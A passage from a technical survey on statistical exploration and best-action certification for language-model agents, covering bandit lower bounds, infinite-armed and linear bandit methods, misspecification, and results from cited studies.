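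Calculating exploration scores outside the model can remedy poor exploration without a better model. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B two peers with success rates of 60% and 40%. With the ordinary prompt, the model mostly chose the worse peer during the last ten rounds in 50% of runs. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced this share to 23.3%. When a calculator supplied the UCB scores and the model only had to choose, the share fell to zero. The model could use the scores but couldn't reliably compute them. An agent that can run code could likewise leave its sampling and stopping rules to a program.

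### Networks trained for pure exploration

A network can also learn through practice how to explore. In *Learning to Explore*, Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on large numbers of simulated bandit problems. One network predicts the best action from the results so far, and another chooses the next action or stops. Each executed action carries a fixed penalty, and a correct prediction at the end earns a reward. Training adjusts the size of this reward until the average error rate meets the target δ.

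The test of this method used Gaussian results with a standard deviation of 0.5, margins of at least 0.4 and δ = 0.1. The trained networks stopped sooner than Track-and-Stop and still met the 90% accuracy target. Track-and-Stop exceeded that target because it collected more evidence than it needed.

The networks also had an advantage over Track-and-Stop because all their training problems had margins of at least 0.4, a minimum that Track-and-Stop does not use. For two actions with a margin of exactly 0.4, knowing this minimum lowers the theoretical bound from about 22 executions to 5.5. The networks could also exploit less obvious regularities, such as learning without instruction to use an action whose results encoded which of the others was best.

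This training provides a weaker guarantee than δ-correctness. The error rate is an average over the training problems, so with δ = 0.1 a network could be wrong on every problem of one type if that type made up a tenth of the training problems and the network was right on all the rest. The average guarantees nothing about problems unlike those in training. Training also requires simulated problems whose best action is known, which an agent facing a new software failure doesn't have.

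*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (Russo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to choices on a continuous scale, such as the dose of a drug. The researchers prove that, under technical conditions, an optimal policy returns a choice within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, again averaged over the training distribution. A trained network only approximates that policy, so the proof doesn't certify the network's answers.

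An agent can still combine learned exploration with a δ-correct guarantee. Garivier and Kaufmann's stopping threshold for success-or-failure results is valid however the actions are chosen. A trained network or a language model could therefore choose what to try next while a program uses the threshold to decide when to stop. If the model explores badly, the agent will wait longer for a certificate or never get one, but the probability of a false certificate stays below δ.

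## Open-ended actions: certifying against options not yet proposed

Every procedure so far compares actions from a list that is complete before sampling starts, but the list is never complete when a language model supplies the actions.

### Why sampling cannot certify the best of all actions

Suppose the agent asks the model for repairs one at a time and executes each of them as often as it likes. The argument has three premises:

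1. The agent learns nothing about an action until the model proposes it.
2. Nothing the agent knows rules out an action that the model proposes extremely rarely.
3. Such an action could be better than everything found so far, by more than the tolerance ε.

Suppose a procedure makes a false declaration with probability at most δ on every problem. Let P be the probability that, on some particular problem, it declares an action best of all within the first n proposals. Now suppose the problem is changed so that each proposal is, with probability q, replaced by a rewrite of the build script that works every time. The rewrite is absent from the first n proposals with probability at least 1 − nq, and in that case the agent sees exactly what it would have seen in the original problem. It therefore makes the same declaration, which is now false, with probability at least P − nq. Since this can't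 exceed δ, P is at most δ + nq. This holds for every q > 0, so P is at most δ. It also holds for every n, so the probability that the agent ever declares an action best of all is at most δ.

The proof that no procedure can certify an exact tie has the same form. A tolerance of ε solved the problem for ties, but it doesn't here because the unseen action may be better by more than ε. In *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits*, Gong and Sellke (2023) give this as the reason the usual guarantee, "within ε of the best", is impossible without assumptions about where the actions come from.

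The third premise fails when an action is already close to perfect. If the agent picks one repair in advance and it succeeds in all 29 executions, the repair's success rate is above 0.9 with 95% confidence. No other repair, proposed or not, can then be better by more than 0.1.

Large samples reduce the problem slowly. After 1,000 proposals, a repair that the model proposes once in 1,000 tries is still missing 37% of the time, and one that it proposes once in 10,000 is missing 90% of the time. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes the same limit in benchmark testing, where a pass rate below 1/n will probably look like zero after n samples. The researchers drew 16,384 to 32,768 samples per problem from each model. Even with 32,768 samples, a problem that the model solves once in 100,000 tries would show no success 72% of the time.

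After an action has been proposed, the agent still has to try it many times, as in the two-action case. For example, *Greedy Is Enough* (2026) shows that when the noise has variance 1, no algorithm can guarantee a better than 75% chance of telling an effect of 0.1 from no effect after 100 trials.

### Settling for the top fraction

The standard fix is to compare an action with the proposal distribution, from which candidates are drawn. In the *infinite-armed bandit*, the agent can at any time draw a new candidate or execute an old one again. Let $v_\eta$ be the value that the best fraction η of proposals reach or exceed. For any proposal distribution, the agent must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, an action with value at least $v_\eta-\varepsilon$. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (Aziz, Anderton and colleagues, 2018) introduced this guarantee.

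Suppose the model proposes pinning (value 0.6) 15% of the time, reverting (0.5) 25% of the time and clearing the cache (0.3) 60% of the time. For η = 0.01, the threshold $v_\eta$ is 0.6, so with a small tolerance only pinning is acceptable. For η = 0.2, the threshold is 0.5, so reverting is acceptable too. If the model also proposes a repair with value 0.9 once in 1,000 tries, the threshold for η = 0.01 remains 0.6, so pinning still satisfies the guarantee even though a much better repair exists.

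Aziz, Anderton and colleagues explain why the agent needs both η and ε. The top fraction η limits how long the agent searches, since there may be almost no proposals within ε of the best value. A large share of proposals may also lie just below the threshold, so the tolerance ε limits how finely the agent compares candidates.

The agent needs 299 proposals to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one from the top 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Finding out which of them is good takes far more executions.

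The lower bound extends the change-of-measure argument. Sort the proposals by value and cut them into slices that each hold a fraction η of the distribution. For every slice below the top, there is an alternative problem in which that slice is the best. Each slice therefore has its own minimum, as each rival did on a fixed list. With about 1/η slices, the total in the hardest problems is of order

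$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For η = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 30,000 executions, ignoring constant factors. To work out the constants for one case, suppose 1% of proposals succeed 60% of the time and the rest just under 50%. The agent has to rule out the possibility that another 1% slice of proposals succeeds just over 70% of the time, since at any lower rate the original top 1% would still be within ε of it. Each execution from a slice supplies about 0.087 units of evidence against that possibility, so the agent needs about 30 executions from each of the 99 lower slices. The proven minimum for one decision is therefore about 3,000 executions, compared with 864 in the whole of Xu and colleagues' command-line experiment.

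### Estimating the threshold, then testing fresh candidates

The simplest method draws enough candidates to include a good one, then looks for the best among them. Aziz, Anderton and colleagues allot half of the error level to each step, which means drawing (1/η)·ln(2/δ) candidates, or 369 here. Their algorithm then repeatedly executes the current leader and its most plausible challenger. If the agent instead executes all 369 equally often and picks the one with the highest success rate, it needs about 1,920 executions of each by Hoeffding's inequality, or about 710,000 in total.

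With this method, a smaller error level δ requires both more candidates and more executions of each, so the total number of executions grows with the square of ln(1/δ). Gong and Sellke avoid this squared growth by splitting the work into two stages.

The first stage estimates the threshold without certifying any individual candidate. The agent draws on the order of ln(1/δ)/η candidates and executes each about ln(1/η)/ε² times, a number that doesn't depend on δ. It ranks them by observed success rate and takes as its estimate the rate at rank 3η/4 times the number of candidates. With 10,000 candidates and η = 0.01, this is the 75th highest rate. Some observed rates will be far from the true ones, but the estimate is wrong only if too many are, and the chance of that falls exponentially with the number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the estimate lies between $v_\eta-\varepsilon/3$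 and $v_{\eta/2}+\varepsilon/3$. No procedure can estimate $v_\eta$ itself on every distribution, because there may be almost no proposals near it, so the range extends up to $v_{\eta/2}$.

In the second stage, the agent draws fresh candidates one at a time, executes each about ln(1/(ηδ))/ε² times, and returns the first whose observed rate is no more than ε/3 below the estimated threshold. It needs on the order of 1/η candidates on average, whatever δ is. A poor candidate's chance of passing this test has to be well below ηδ because there may be about 99 poor candidates for every good one. If poor candidates passed 5% of the time, about five would pass for every good candidate. If the agent tries on the order of ln(1/δ)/η candidates without accepting one, it stops and reports failure.

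Together, the two stages use an expected number of executions of order

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)\,\ln(1/\eta)}{\eta\,\varepsilon^2},$$

which is larger than the lower bound by a factor of ln(1/η). The factor comes from the first stage. If 5% of poor candidates looked good, then among 10,000 candidates there would be about 495 false leaders and only 100 real ones. Each candidate therefore needs enough executions to make such errors rarer than η. For η = 0.01 the factor is 4.6, which raises 30,000 to about 138,000, again before constants.

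Gong and Sellke leave the constants unspecified. Filling them in from the steps of their proof gives hundreds of millions of executions for this case, so the simple method, with 710,000, needs far fewer at δ = 0.05. The two-stage method would need fewer executions only at error levels far below anything an agent needs. Its one practical advantage is that it can run in a few large batches. The first stage is a single batch, and the second can test groups of candidates that double in size.

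A hard limit on the number of executions changes the result, because the agent cannot continue when it is unlucky. Gong and Sellke show that the budget it needs then grows like ln(1/δ)·(ln ln(1/δ))² as δ tends to zero, even if it knows the threshold. The leading term does not depend on the top fraction η.

### Distributions that are easier than the worst case

The lower bound describes a distribution in which nearly all proposals are just bad enough to be unacceptable. Real proposals may vary more, which makes most of them easier to rule out. Pilliat (2025), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, gives a measure that takes this into account. Up to logarithmic factors, finding a candidate in the top fraction η takes

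$$\max_{\nu\ge 2\eta}\ \frac{\sigma^2\,\nu}{\eta\,(v_\eta-v_\nu)^2}$$

executions, and never fewer than 1/η. The ratio ν/η counts how many candidates around rank ν the agent meets for each good one, and the squared difference measures how hard they are to tell apart.

Suppose σ = 1/2 and 1% of repairs succeed 60% of the time. If all the others succeed 50% of the time, the expression is 2,500. If instead the next-best 9% succeed 50% of the time and the remaining 90% succeed 30% of the time, it falls to about 280.

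Pilliat's algorithm achieves this without knowing the distribution, and its guarantee holds at every moment. But the agent can't use it as a certificate, because the fraction reached at any time depends on the unknown values. The theorem's constants also make the guarantee vacuous until the agent has executed actions more than a billion times, although a practical version of the algorithm performs well in simulations.

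Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam (2018), in *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs*, also study how to pick a good action without proving that it is good. They ran a standard algorithm on random subsets of 3,795 captions from the *New Yorker* contest. With a small subset, it quickly found a fairly good caption but then stopped improving, because the subset contained nothing better. Their algorithm draws n candidates, executes each once, discards the worse half, executes each survivor twice as many times, and repeats. With 1,024 candidates this takes 10,240 executions, including 512 for each of the last two candidates in the final round. If n is large enough, the candidate it returns is within ε of the best with high probability, but the required n again depends on the unknown distribution.

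A stronger assumption makes the best action itself attainable. de Heide, Cheshire and colleagues (2021), in *Bandits with many optimal arms*, suppose that a positive share p* of the proposals have the best value and that all the others are at least Δ below it. No better action can then be hidden among the rare proposals, because the rarest actions that matter still have a combined share of p*. If the agent sets η no higher than p* and ε below Δ, the only acceptable actions are the best ones, and a top-fraction guarantee becomes a guarantee of the best value. de Heide and colleagues put the number of executions at order

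$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)\,\ln(1/\Delta)}{p^*\,\Delta^2}.$$

If pinning makes up 15% of proposals and no other action comes within 0.1 of it in value, the main factor, ln(1/δ)/(p*Δ²), is about 2,000 at δ = 0.05. If pinning makes up 1% of proposals, the factor is about 30,000.

The algorithm runs on a fixed budget without knowing p* or Δ. In each round it keeps the better half of its candidates and adds some new ones, in case it discarded good ones before it had enough data to judge them. To certify the final pick, the agent must know how large a budget is enough, which requires lower bounds on both p* and Δ. As with the other theorems, the proven constants are impractical. For p* = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, they guarantee an error below 5% only after about 120 billion executions.

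The assumption is plausible when a model words the same repair in many ways, since all versions have the same value. It is less plausible for generated code, where small differences may lower the success rate by much less than Δ. More importantly, sampling can't confirm it. An agent that has seen 1,000 proposals can't rule out a better action that the model proposes once in a million tries, so the assumption has to come from knowledge of the task.

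### A certificate relative to the model's own proposals

When a language model supplies the candidates, the proposal distribution depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. "Within 0.1 of the top 1%" therefore refers to the top 1% of what this model proposes in this state. If the model only ever proposes clearing the cache, that action is in its top 1%, and the guarantee holds before anything has been executed. A certificate should include the source of its candidates.

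A better proposer can considerably reduce the number of executions the agent needs. If 1% of a model's proposals are good, the agent needs 299 proposals to see a good one with 95% probability. If 20% are good, it needs 14, and the lower bound falls from on the order of 30,000 executions to on the order of 1,500. But to get this reduction, the agent has to raise η to 0.2, so it certifies a different claim about a different distribution. If it keeps η at 0.01, it needs about as many executions as before, but the claim is stronger because the top 1% of the better model's proposals are better actions.

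The agent can also save executions by merging duplicate proposals, because proposing an action usually takes far fewer resources than executing it. Suppose it draws 369 proposals, and each is to pin, revert or clear the cache. With probability at least 97.5%, one of these three actions is in the top 1%. Comparing the three takes about 2,900 executions, while the same method needed 710,000 for 369 distinct candidates. This works only if the agent can tell when two proposals are the same action. If they are merely similar, it needs an assumption about how their results are related, which the next section covers.

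The count of 299 also requires independent proposals. If the agent shows the model its earlier proposals and asks for something different, it may find a good action sooner, but the calculation no longer applies. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) shows this trade-off in diffusion language models, which generate text by refining a whole passage at once. Forcing samples to differ raised the chance of finding a correct solution within 16 tries. But over all runs, totaling 640 samples per problem, this method solved 192 to 197 of 200 school mathematics problems, while ordinary sampling solved 198.

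In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2026) tested language models at proposing candidates from large sets of actions. They called a model once for a short list of candidates, then ran UCB on the list for 1,000 rounds. The score was the average expected reward over all rounds, so it depended on the whole list, not just its best candidate.

In one task, the actions were 1,682 films and the rewards came from the ratings of one of 943 users. Ten films chosen by Mistral-7B earned about 735 points over 1,000 rounds and ten chosen by Qwen-2.5 earned about 672, compared with 570 for ten random films. With 19 films, Mistral-7B's choices earned 675 and Qwen-2.5's earned 678, compared with 617 for one random film from each of the 19 genres and 600 for 19 random films.

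In another task, GPT-4o suggested titles for research papers from their abstracts. The reward was the similarity in meaning between the suggested and actual titles, with 1 for a perfect match. Harris and Slivkins list results for five fields of physics and mathematics, where the average reward ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 for a single suggestion and from 0.68 to 0.83 for lists of five. These suggestions scored higher than titles suggested from the field alone, but typically still well below the actual title. An agent could therefore certify the best of the five suggestions and still be far from the best possible title.

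The third task used open-ended questions with an intentionally contrarian target answer. The models scored about 0.5 to 0.6, while random points in the space of meanings scored below 0.1. Random points are a very weak baseline, since in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are unlikely to resemble any sensible answer. Lists of three or four answers typically worked best, presumably because longer lists also gave UCB more poor candidates to try.

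Harris and Slivkins found the models less useful for using past results to choose among actions. GPT-5-mini made no errors when it only had to find the option with the highest average. But when the best option depended on the circumstances, every model they tested did worse than a simple linear regression.

### How often a model's samples contain a good action

Agents usually draw only a few proposals at each step. Eight independent proposals have a 7.7% chance of including one from the top 1% and a 57% chance of including one from the top 10%. The strongest claim that holds with 95% probability is that the best of the eight is in the top 31%, or in the top 53% if there are only four proposals.

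Even so, a few proposals often include something better than the model's usual choice. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) had TMAX-9B, a small model trained for command-line tasks, propose several actions at each step, and a second model chose one before anything ran. When the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol chose, the success rate rose from 50.0% without selection to 64.6% with four proposals and 68.0% with eight. Since GPT-5.6 Sol could only select from the proposals, TMAX-9B must have proposed better actions than it usually took.

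TMAX-9B had more trouble recognizing good actions than proposing them. It succeeded only 51.0% of the time when it chose from a list of its own eight proposals, and 54.8% when it compared them in pairs. Kang and colleagues had no record of which individual actions were good, so their evidence is indirect. It shows that some proposals were better than the usual action, but not how close any of them came to the best action.

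Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, independently tested the same idea with larger proposers, Qwen3.6-35B and K2-Horizon-375B. Choosing among four or eight proposals improved success by 5–10%, while two proposals gave nearly the same results as one. The selecting models were again stronger than the proposers. Bhandari and colleagues also prove that this kind of selection helps whenever the chosen actions are at least as good as the proposer's usual ones, on average over the states the agent visits. This condition is far weaker than requiring a certificate at each step.

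Averages like these can hide large differences between tasks. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the model gpt5.3-codex wrote formal specifications for 581 programming problems, three times each. It solved 56–58% of them per run, 75.6% at least once and 34.8% all three times. If it had a 57% chance of solving each problem, it would have solved about 92% at least once and 18% every time, so it must solve some problems almost always and others very rarely. Each attempt was a complete specification, so the figures describe whole solutions, not single actions.

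The 142 problems with no success in three runs may still be within the model's reach. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) therefore prefers "success rate" to "coverage", because "coverage" suggests that a problem is either solved or not. If a model solves a problem with probability p per try, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. Across many problems, the unsolved share can fall much more slowly. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that it falls only as a power of k if the number of problems with very small p follows a power law, because the problems that remain are the ones with the smallest p. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many tries.

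## Assumptions that let one action's result inform about others

The bounds so far treat actions as unrelated, so executing one repair gives no evidence about another. But real actions often share parts. Suppose a repair consists of a library version, a compiler setting and a cache policy, with 20 options for each, which makes 8,000 possible repairs. If each option adds a fixed amount to the probability of success, 58 unknown numbers determine all 8,000 success probabilities, and executing one repair gives evidence about every other repair that shares an option with it.

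Huang, Ajallooeian and colleagues (2017), in *Structured Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, put this idea in a general form. The agent knows a function that turns a list of unknown quantities into the value of every action, and each trial measures one of these quantities with noise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the expected number of trials is at least the smallest total $\sum_i n_i$ for which

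$$\sum_i n_i u_i^2\ \ge\ 2\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}$$

holds for every change u in the quantities that would make a different action best. Here $n_i$ is the number of trials of quantity i. This is the change-of-measure argument again, but the only alternatives are problems that obey the known function. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound. With fewer alternatives to rule out, the agent needs fewer trials, but its certificate is valid only if the real problem obeys the function too.

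### Linear values

The most studied structure is linear. Each action has a known *feature vector* x of d numbers, and its value is $x^\top\theta$, where θ is an unknown vector that all actions share. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of model to drug discovery. A base molecule has five sites where chemists can attach a group of atoms, with 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4 alternatives respectively, which gives 960 compounds. Under the model, each group adds a fixed amount to the compound's effect, so 21 numbers are enough to describe all 960.

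The agent estimates θ by least squares from all its executions together. How precise the estimate is depends on how the agent divides its executions. If a proportion $w_x$ goes to action x, define the matrix $\Lambda(w)=\sum_x w_x\,xx^\top$. After n executions, the estimated difference between the best action x* and a rival x has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(x^*-x)^\top\Lambda(w)^{-1}(x^*-x)$. Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, therefore measure the difficulty of a linear problem by

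$$H_{\mathrm{lin}}=\min_{w}\ \max_{x\neq x^*}\ \frac{(x^*-x)^\top\Lambda(w)^{-1}(x^*-x)}{\Delta_x^2},$$

where $\Delta_x$ is the margin over x. For Gaussian results, every δ-correct procedure needs at least $2\sigma^2H_{\mathrm{lin}}\,\mathrm{kl}(\delta,1-\delta)$ executions on average. Finding the best w is a problem in experimental design, the branch of statistics that asks which measurements to take.

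Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the executions can be divided so that $x^\top\Lambda(w)^{-1}x$ is at most d for every action. Therefore $H_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is at most $4d/\Delta_{\min}^2$, however many actions there are.

The table assumes 10,000 actions with 10 features, where every rival is 0.1 behind the best, and uses σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05. Its second row is for a procedure that fixes the number of executions in advance, checks once at the end, and certifies an action if its lead over every rival is large enough. The figures give the number of executions at which the required lead falls to 0.1.

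| | Unrelated actions | Linear in 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1,350,000 | at most 5,300 |
| Simple procedure | 12,200,000 | 24,400 |
| Different actions executed | 10,000 | at most 55 |

The last row follows from the fact, used by Li and colleagues, that a suitable design never needs more than d(d+1)/2 different actions. The agent can therefore certify the best of 10,000 actions while leaving 9,945 of them untried. Doubling the list to 20,000 actions raises the simple procedure's total by about 6%, because the total depends on the number of actions only through a logarithm.

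Soare and colleagues point out that when an agent chooses actions based on earlier results, the standard interval is wider by a factor of about √d, which multiplies the executions needed by d and cancels the benefit of adapting. Their procedure avoids this by fixing the division of executions within each phase. After each phase, it drops the actions that have clearly lost and computes a new division. *Optimal Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2020) later gave an algorithm whose number of executions matches the lower bound.

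Success probabilities can't be exactly linear over a wide range, since they must stay between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues also cover models that pass the linear score through a curve, such as the logistic curve. Their guarantee then worsens in proportion to one over the square of the curve's smallest slope. The logistic curve has slope 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so including one nearly perfect action can make the guarantee over 600 times worse. The actual problem may be much easier than the guarantee implies.

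### Sampling actions that cannot win

When actions are unrelated, an agent stops executing an action once it is clearly not the best, but when values are linear, such an action can still be the most useful one to execute because its result also gives information about the others.

Suppose an agent has to choose between waiting 30 and 31 seconds before it retries a failed download, and each extra second adds 0.01 to the probability of success. Comparing the two settings directly takes at least 53,000 executions at δ = 0.05. If the agent can try any wait from 0 to 60 seconds in a test environment, it can compare 0 and 60 instead, without executing either of the settings it is choosing between. The success probabilities at these extremes differ by 0.60, so the agent can estimate the effect of one second far more precisely, and the minimum falls by a factor of 3,600, to about 15 executions.

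Soare and colleagues give an example in which the action that helps compare the top two is itself a candidate. The top two actions have values of 2 and 1.9999. A third has a value of 0, but its features point almost exactly along the difference between the features of the top two. With two features, the best design gives the third action about 99.5% of the executions and needs roughly 40,000 times fewer executions than comparing the top two directly.

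Kim (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits*, treats the actions an agent may test and the actions it may finally choose as two separate sets. This suits an agent whose real options are irreversible but which can test harmless actions with related features. The approach fails if two options differ in a feature that none of the testable actions vary, because the required number of executions is then infinite under the bound.

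### Many reasoning traces, few answers

A language model can reach the same final answer through many reasoning traces. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, drew many samples from two small models on mathematics problems and found fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. If a trace's value depends only on its answer, one might expect the amount of evidence needed to learn to depend on the number of answers rather than the number of traces.

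Song and colleagues prove that this is false without a further assumption. Let K be the number of traces and s the number that lead to the best answer, which is better than the others by Δ. Over T trials, any algorithm can suffer a regret of order

$$\Delta\cdot\min\{T,\ K/s\}.$$

The proof places the s good traces at random among the K. The learner finds out where a trace leads only by trying it, so knowing that there are few answers doesn't help it find a good trace. Suppose 10,000 traces lead to 20 answers, but only five lead to the best one. The learner then needs about 1,670 tries on average to reach the best answer once, even with noiseless results. If each answer had 500 traces, the learner would see all 20 answers within about 72 tries on average.

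To remove the dependence on K, Song and colleagues assume that the learner generalizes across traces. In the strong version, once the learner has seen an answer, it can recognize and avoid every other trace that leads there, so it finds all 20 answers in at most 20 tries. In a weaker version, it can avoid only some of those traces. If it can avoid 90% of the traces to each wrong answer, their bound on the search for the best answer falls from 2,000 tries to about 200.

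They acknowledge that this assumption is unusual because it concerns the learner rather than the problem. It is plausible for a model in training, where an update on one trace also changes the probability of similar traces. A frozen model that draws each trace independently can't use earlier results to avoid any traces.

Their results concern regret, but grouping also reduces the evidence needed for a certificate. Once the agent has one trace for each of the 20 answers, it has only 20 values to compare. With margins of 0.1, the lower bound is about 3,800 executions, compared with 1.35 million for 10,000 unrelated traces. Unless the agent also knows that there is no 21st answer, it can certify only the best of the answers it has found or settle for a top-fraction guarantee. A coding agent can group repairs in a similar way. Two repairs that leave the saved copy in exactly the same state have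 the same value under the same continuation, and the agent can check whether the states match before it finishes the task.

### Few relevant tools among many

An agent may have thousands of tools, of which only a few matter for its work. *Greedy Is Enough* claims that an agent can find the k relevant tools among M with a number of samples of order k·d·ln M, which grows only logarithmically with the number of tools. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

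1. The agent describes its current state by d numbers, and a tool's expected reward is a linear function of them. For every tool outside the relevant k, this function is zero.
2. The states are independent from one trial to the next, average to zero and vary in every direction.
3. The effect of each relevant tool is large enough to stand out from the noise.
4. The data on irrelevant tools do not resemble the data on relevant ones.
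5. Each relevant tool already has on the order of d·ln M trials.

The algorithm picks the tool whose trials correlate most strongly with the rewards, fits that tool's effect, subtracts it, and repeats this k times.

The fifth assumption hides most of the difficulty. With 10,000 tools, 10 of them relevant, and d = 10, each relevant tool needs about 92 trials, ignoring constant factors, and the claimed total is about 921. The 10 relevant tools use all of those trials, leaving none for the other 9,990. The agent can therefore reach the claimed total only if it already knows which tools to try. Otherwise it has to try every tool 92 times, or about 921,000 trials in total. The number of trials per tool is still logarithmic, but the total is that number multiplied by the number of tools.

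The fourth assumption holds automatically because each trial involves a single tool, so the data on different tools never overlap. For the same reason, a trial of one tool provides no evidence about any other, which is why sparsity helps so little here. In compressed sensing, the field the algorithm comes from, each measurement mixes many unknowns, so a few measurements can locate the ones that matter. An agent might get a similar benefit from trials that involve many tools at once, such as running a task with half of them switched off.

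The paper's lower bound supports this reading. According to the paper, finding the best action without sparsity takes on the order of M/Δ² samples. But the proof uses problems in which exactly one action has value Δ and the rest have value zero, which is as sparse as a problem can be, so sparsity alone doesn't remove the dependence on M. The two theorems are compatible only because the first assumes that the relevant tools already have enough trials.

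The method could still help analyze records from a system whose users already favor the right tools. But an analyst can't tell from those records whether they contain enough trials of every relevant tool, since a good tool with few trials looks much like a useless one.

### Similar descriptions, similar values

Some systems assume only that similar actions have similar values. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026), which chooses workflows for language-model agents, represents queries and workflows as embeddings, lists of numbers meant to place texts with similar meanings close together. It assumes that expected reward is Lipschitz in the embedding, so the difference in expected reward between two points is at most a constant times the distance between them.

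Under this assumption, testing one action well gives information about its whole neighborhood. But the number of neighborhoods grows quickly with the dimension. In 10 dimensions, halving the tolerance can multiply that number by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) reports a related trade-off for a linear bandit algorithm run on text embeddings. With 2 to 16 dimensions, the algorithm learned very fast but leveled off at low accuracy, while with up to 768 dimensions it became more accurate but needed more samples.

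The assumption that similar actions have similar results can also be false for an agent's commands. "Delete the build cache" and "delete the build script" are close in wording and probably in many embeddings, but their results are very different.

### When the structure is slightly wrong

In the download example, suppose the success rate rises by 0.01 per second as before, except that the service cuts off some connections at 31 seconds. The success rate there is 0.49 instead of the 0.51 that the straight line predicts. This deviation of 0.02 is enough to make waiting 30 seconds, with a success rate of 0.50, the better choice. An agent that tests only 0 and 60 seconds will still certify 31 seconds, and the more executions it uses, the more likely it is to make this error.

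Réda, Tirinzoni and Degenne (2021) measured such errors in simulations in *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification*. The task was to find the best three of 10 actions at δ = 0.05. A standard linear algorithm worked well when the values were exactly linear. When the researchers shifted one action's value by 5, far more than the margin of 0.28, the algorithm was wrong in 96% of runs. With a stricter stopping threshold that had a theoretical guarantee, it was wrong in every run.

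That deviation is extreme, but its effect depends on its size relative to the margin. If no value deviates from the linear model by more than γ, the difference between two values changes by at most 2γ. The linear model therefore has the same best action as the real problem whenever γ is less than half the smallest margin. *Near Instance Optimal Model Selection for Pure Exploration Linear Bandits* (2021) uses the same condition and shows that, when it fails, an agent can still find an action whose shortfall is at most of order √d·γ.

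Réda and colleagues' two real datasets fall on opposite sides of this line. In the epilepsy drug data, the estimated deviation was 0.02 and the margin was 0.062, and the linear methods needed about a tenth as many samples as an unstructured one. In the music recommendation data, the deviation was 0.206 and the margin was only 0.022. The linear algorithm's guarantee no longer held, and the unstructured algorithm was correct but too slow to be practical.

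An agent that knows a limit on the deviation can allow for it. Li and colleagues widen each interval by γ√d. With 10 features and γ = 0.01, every interval extends at least 0.032 in each direction, however many executions the agent uses. Two intervals can separate only if the estimated lead exceeds 0.063, so this method can't certify smaller margins. Réda and colleagues' algorithm avoids this restriction by also computing an unstructured stopping threshold and using the lower of the two. It remains δ-correct as long as the deviation stays within the stated limit.

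Allowing for a deviation from the linear model increases the evidence the agent needs, even if the actual deviation is zero, because its certificate has to be valid on every problem within the stated limit. Réda and colleagues prove that no δ-correct algorithm can avoid this by adapting to the true deviation. They also prove that once the allowed deviation exceeds some finite threshold, which is at most the difference between the highest and lowest action values, the lower bound is the same as for unrelated actions. In their simulations with a margin of about 0.4, allowing a deviation of 1 removed nearly all the benefit of the linear model.

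An agent can do much better when a disturbance affects all actions alike. Kim's model adds a shift to each result that can change arbitrarily from trial to trial but does not depend on the action chosen. For example, a busy server might make every repair less likely to succeed for an hour. To cancel the shift, the agent picks each action at random with fixed probabilities, then fits the results to the *centered* features, which are each action's features minus their average under those probabilities. This works on average because the centered features average to zero whatever the shift is. Up to logarithmic factors, the agent needs as many trials as in a linear problem without shifts, with features measured relative to one reference action, plus a term of order d².

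In Kim's simulations with a margin of 0.04 and δ = 0.1, a linear algorithm that ignored the shift was wrong in all 100 runs. Kim's algorithm made no errors and used about 188,000 samples, a tenth as many as an earlier method for the same model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the linear algorithm because its model had no constant term. The shift averaged about 1, which can make such a model overrate the runner-up by up to 0.18. Adding a constant term would remove that part of the error.

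A test on real ratings is more convincing. Some people rate every joke high and others rate every joke low, so each rater shifts all their ratings up or down. To find the best of eight jokes, Kim's algorithm needed about 61,500 ratings and was right in 97% of runs. The better of two ordinary algorithms needed about 105,900 ratings, even though Kim chose that algorithm's noise setting afterward to use the fewest ratings with an error rate below 10%.

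Centering doesn't help in the download example, because the cutoff affects only one setting. Nor does it correct an evaluator that favors particular actions.

### Testing the structure

Réda and colleagues describe two earlier ways to test for linearity, both designed to keep regret low. One samples a subset of the actions before learning starts and then chooses between a linear and an unstructured algorithm. The other keeps testing during learning and switches when the linear model fails.

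The result on adaptation means that an agent can't rely on such tests for a certificate. If a test could reliably show that the values were linear, the agent could use the linear procedure, which needs less evidence, whenever the test passed, and no δ-correct procedure can do that. An action the agent has never executed may deviate from the line without affecting the data. In the download example, a straight line perfectly fits any two success rates at 0 and 60 seconds. To detect the deviation of 0.02 at 31 seconds, the agent would have to execute that setting about 3,300 times, even if it already knew the line exactly.

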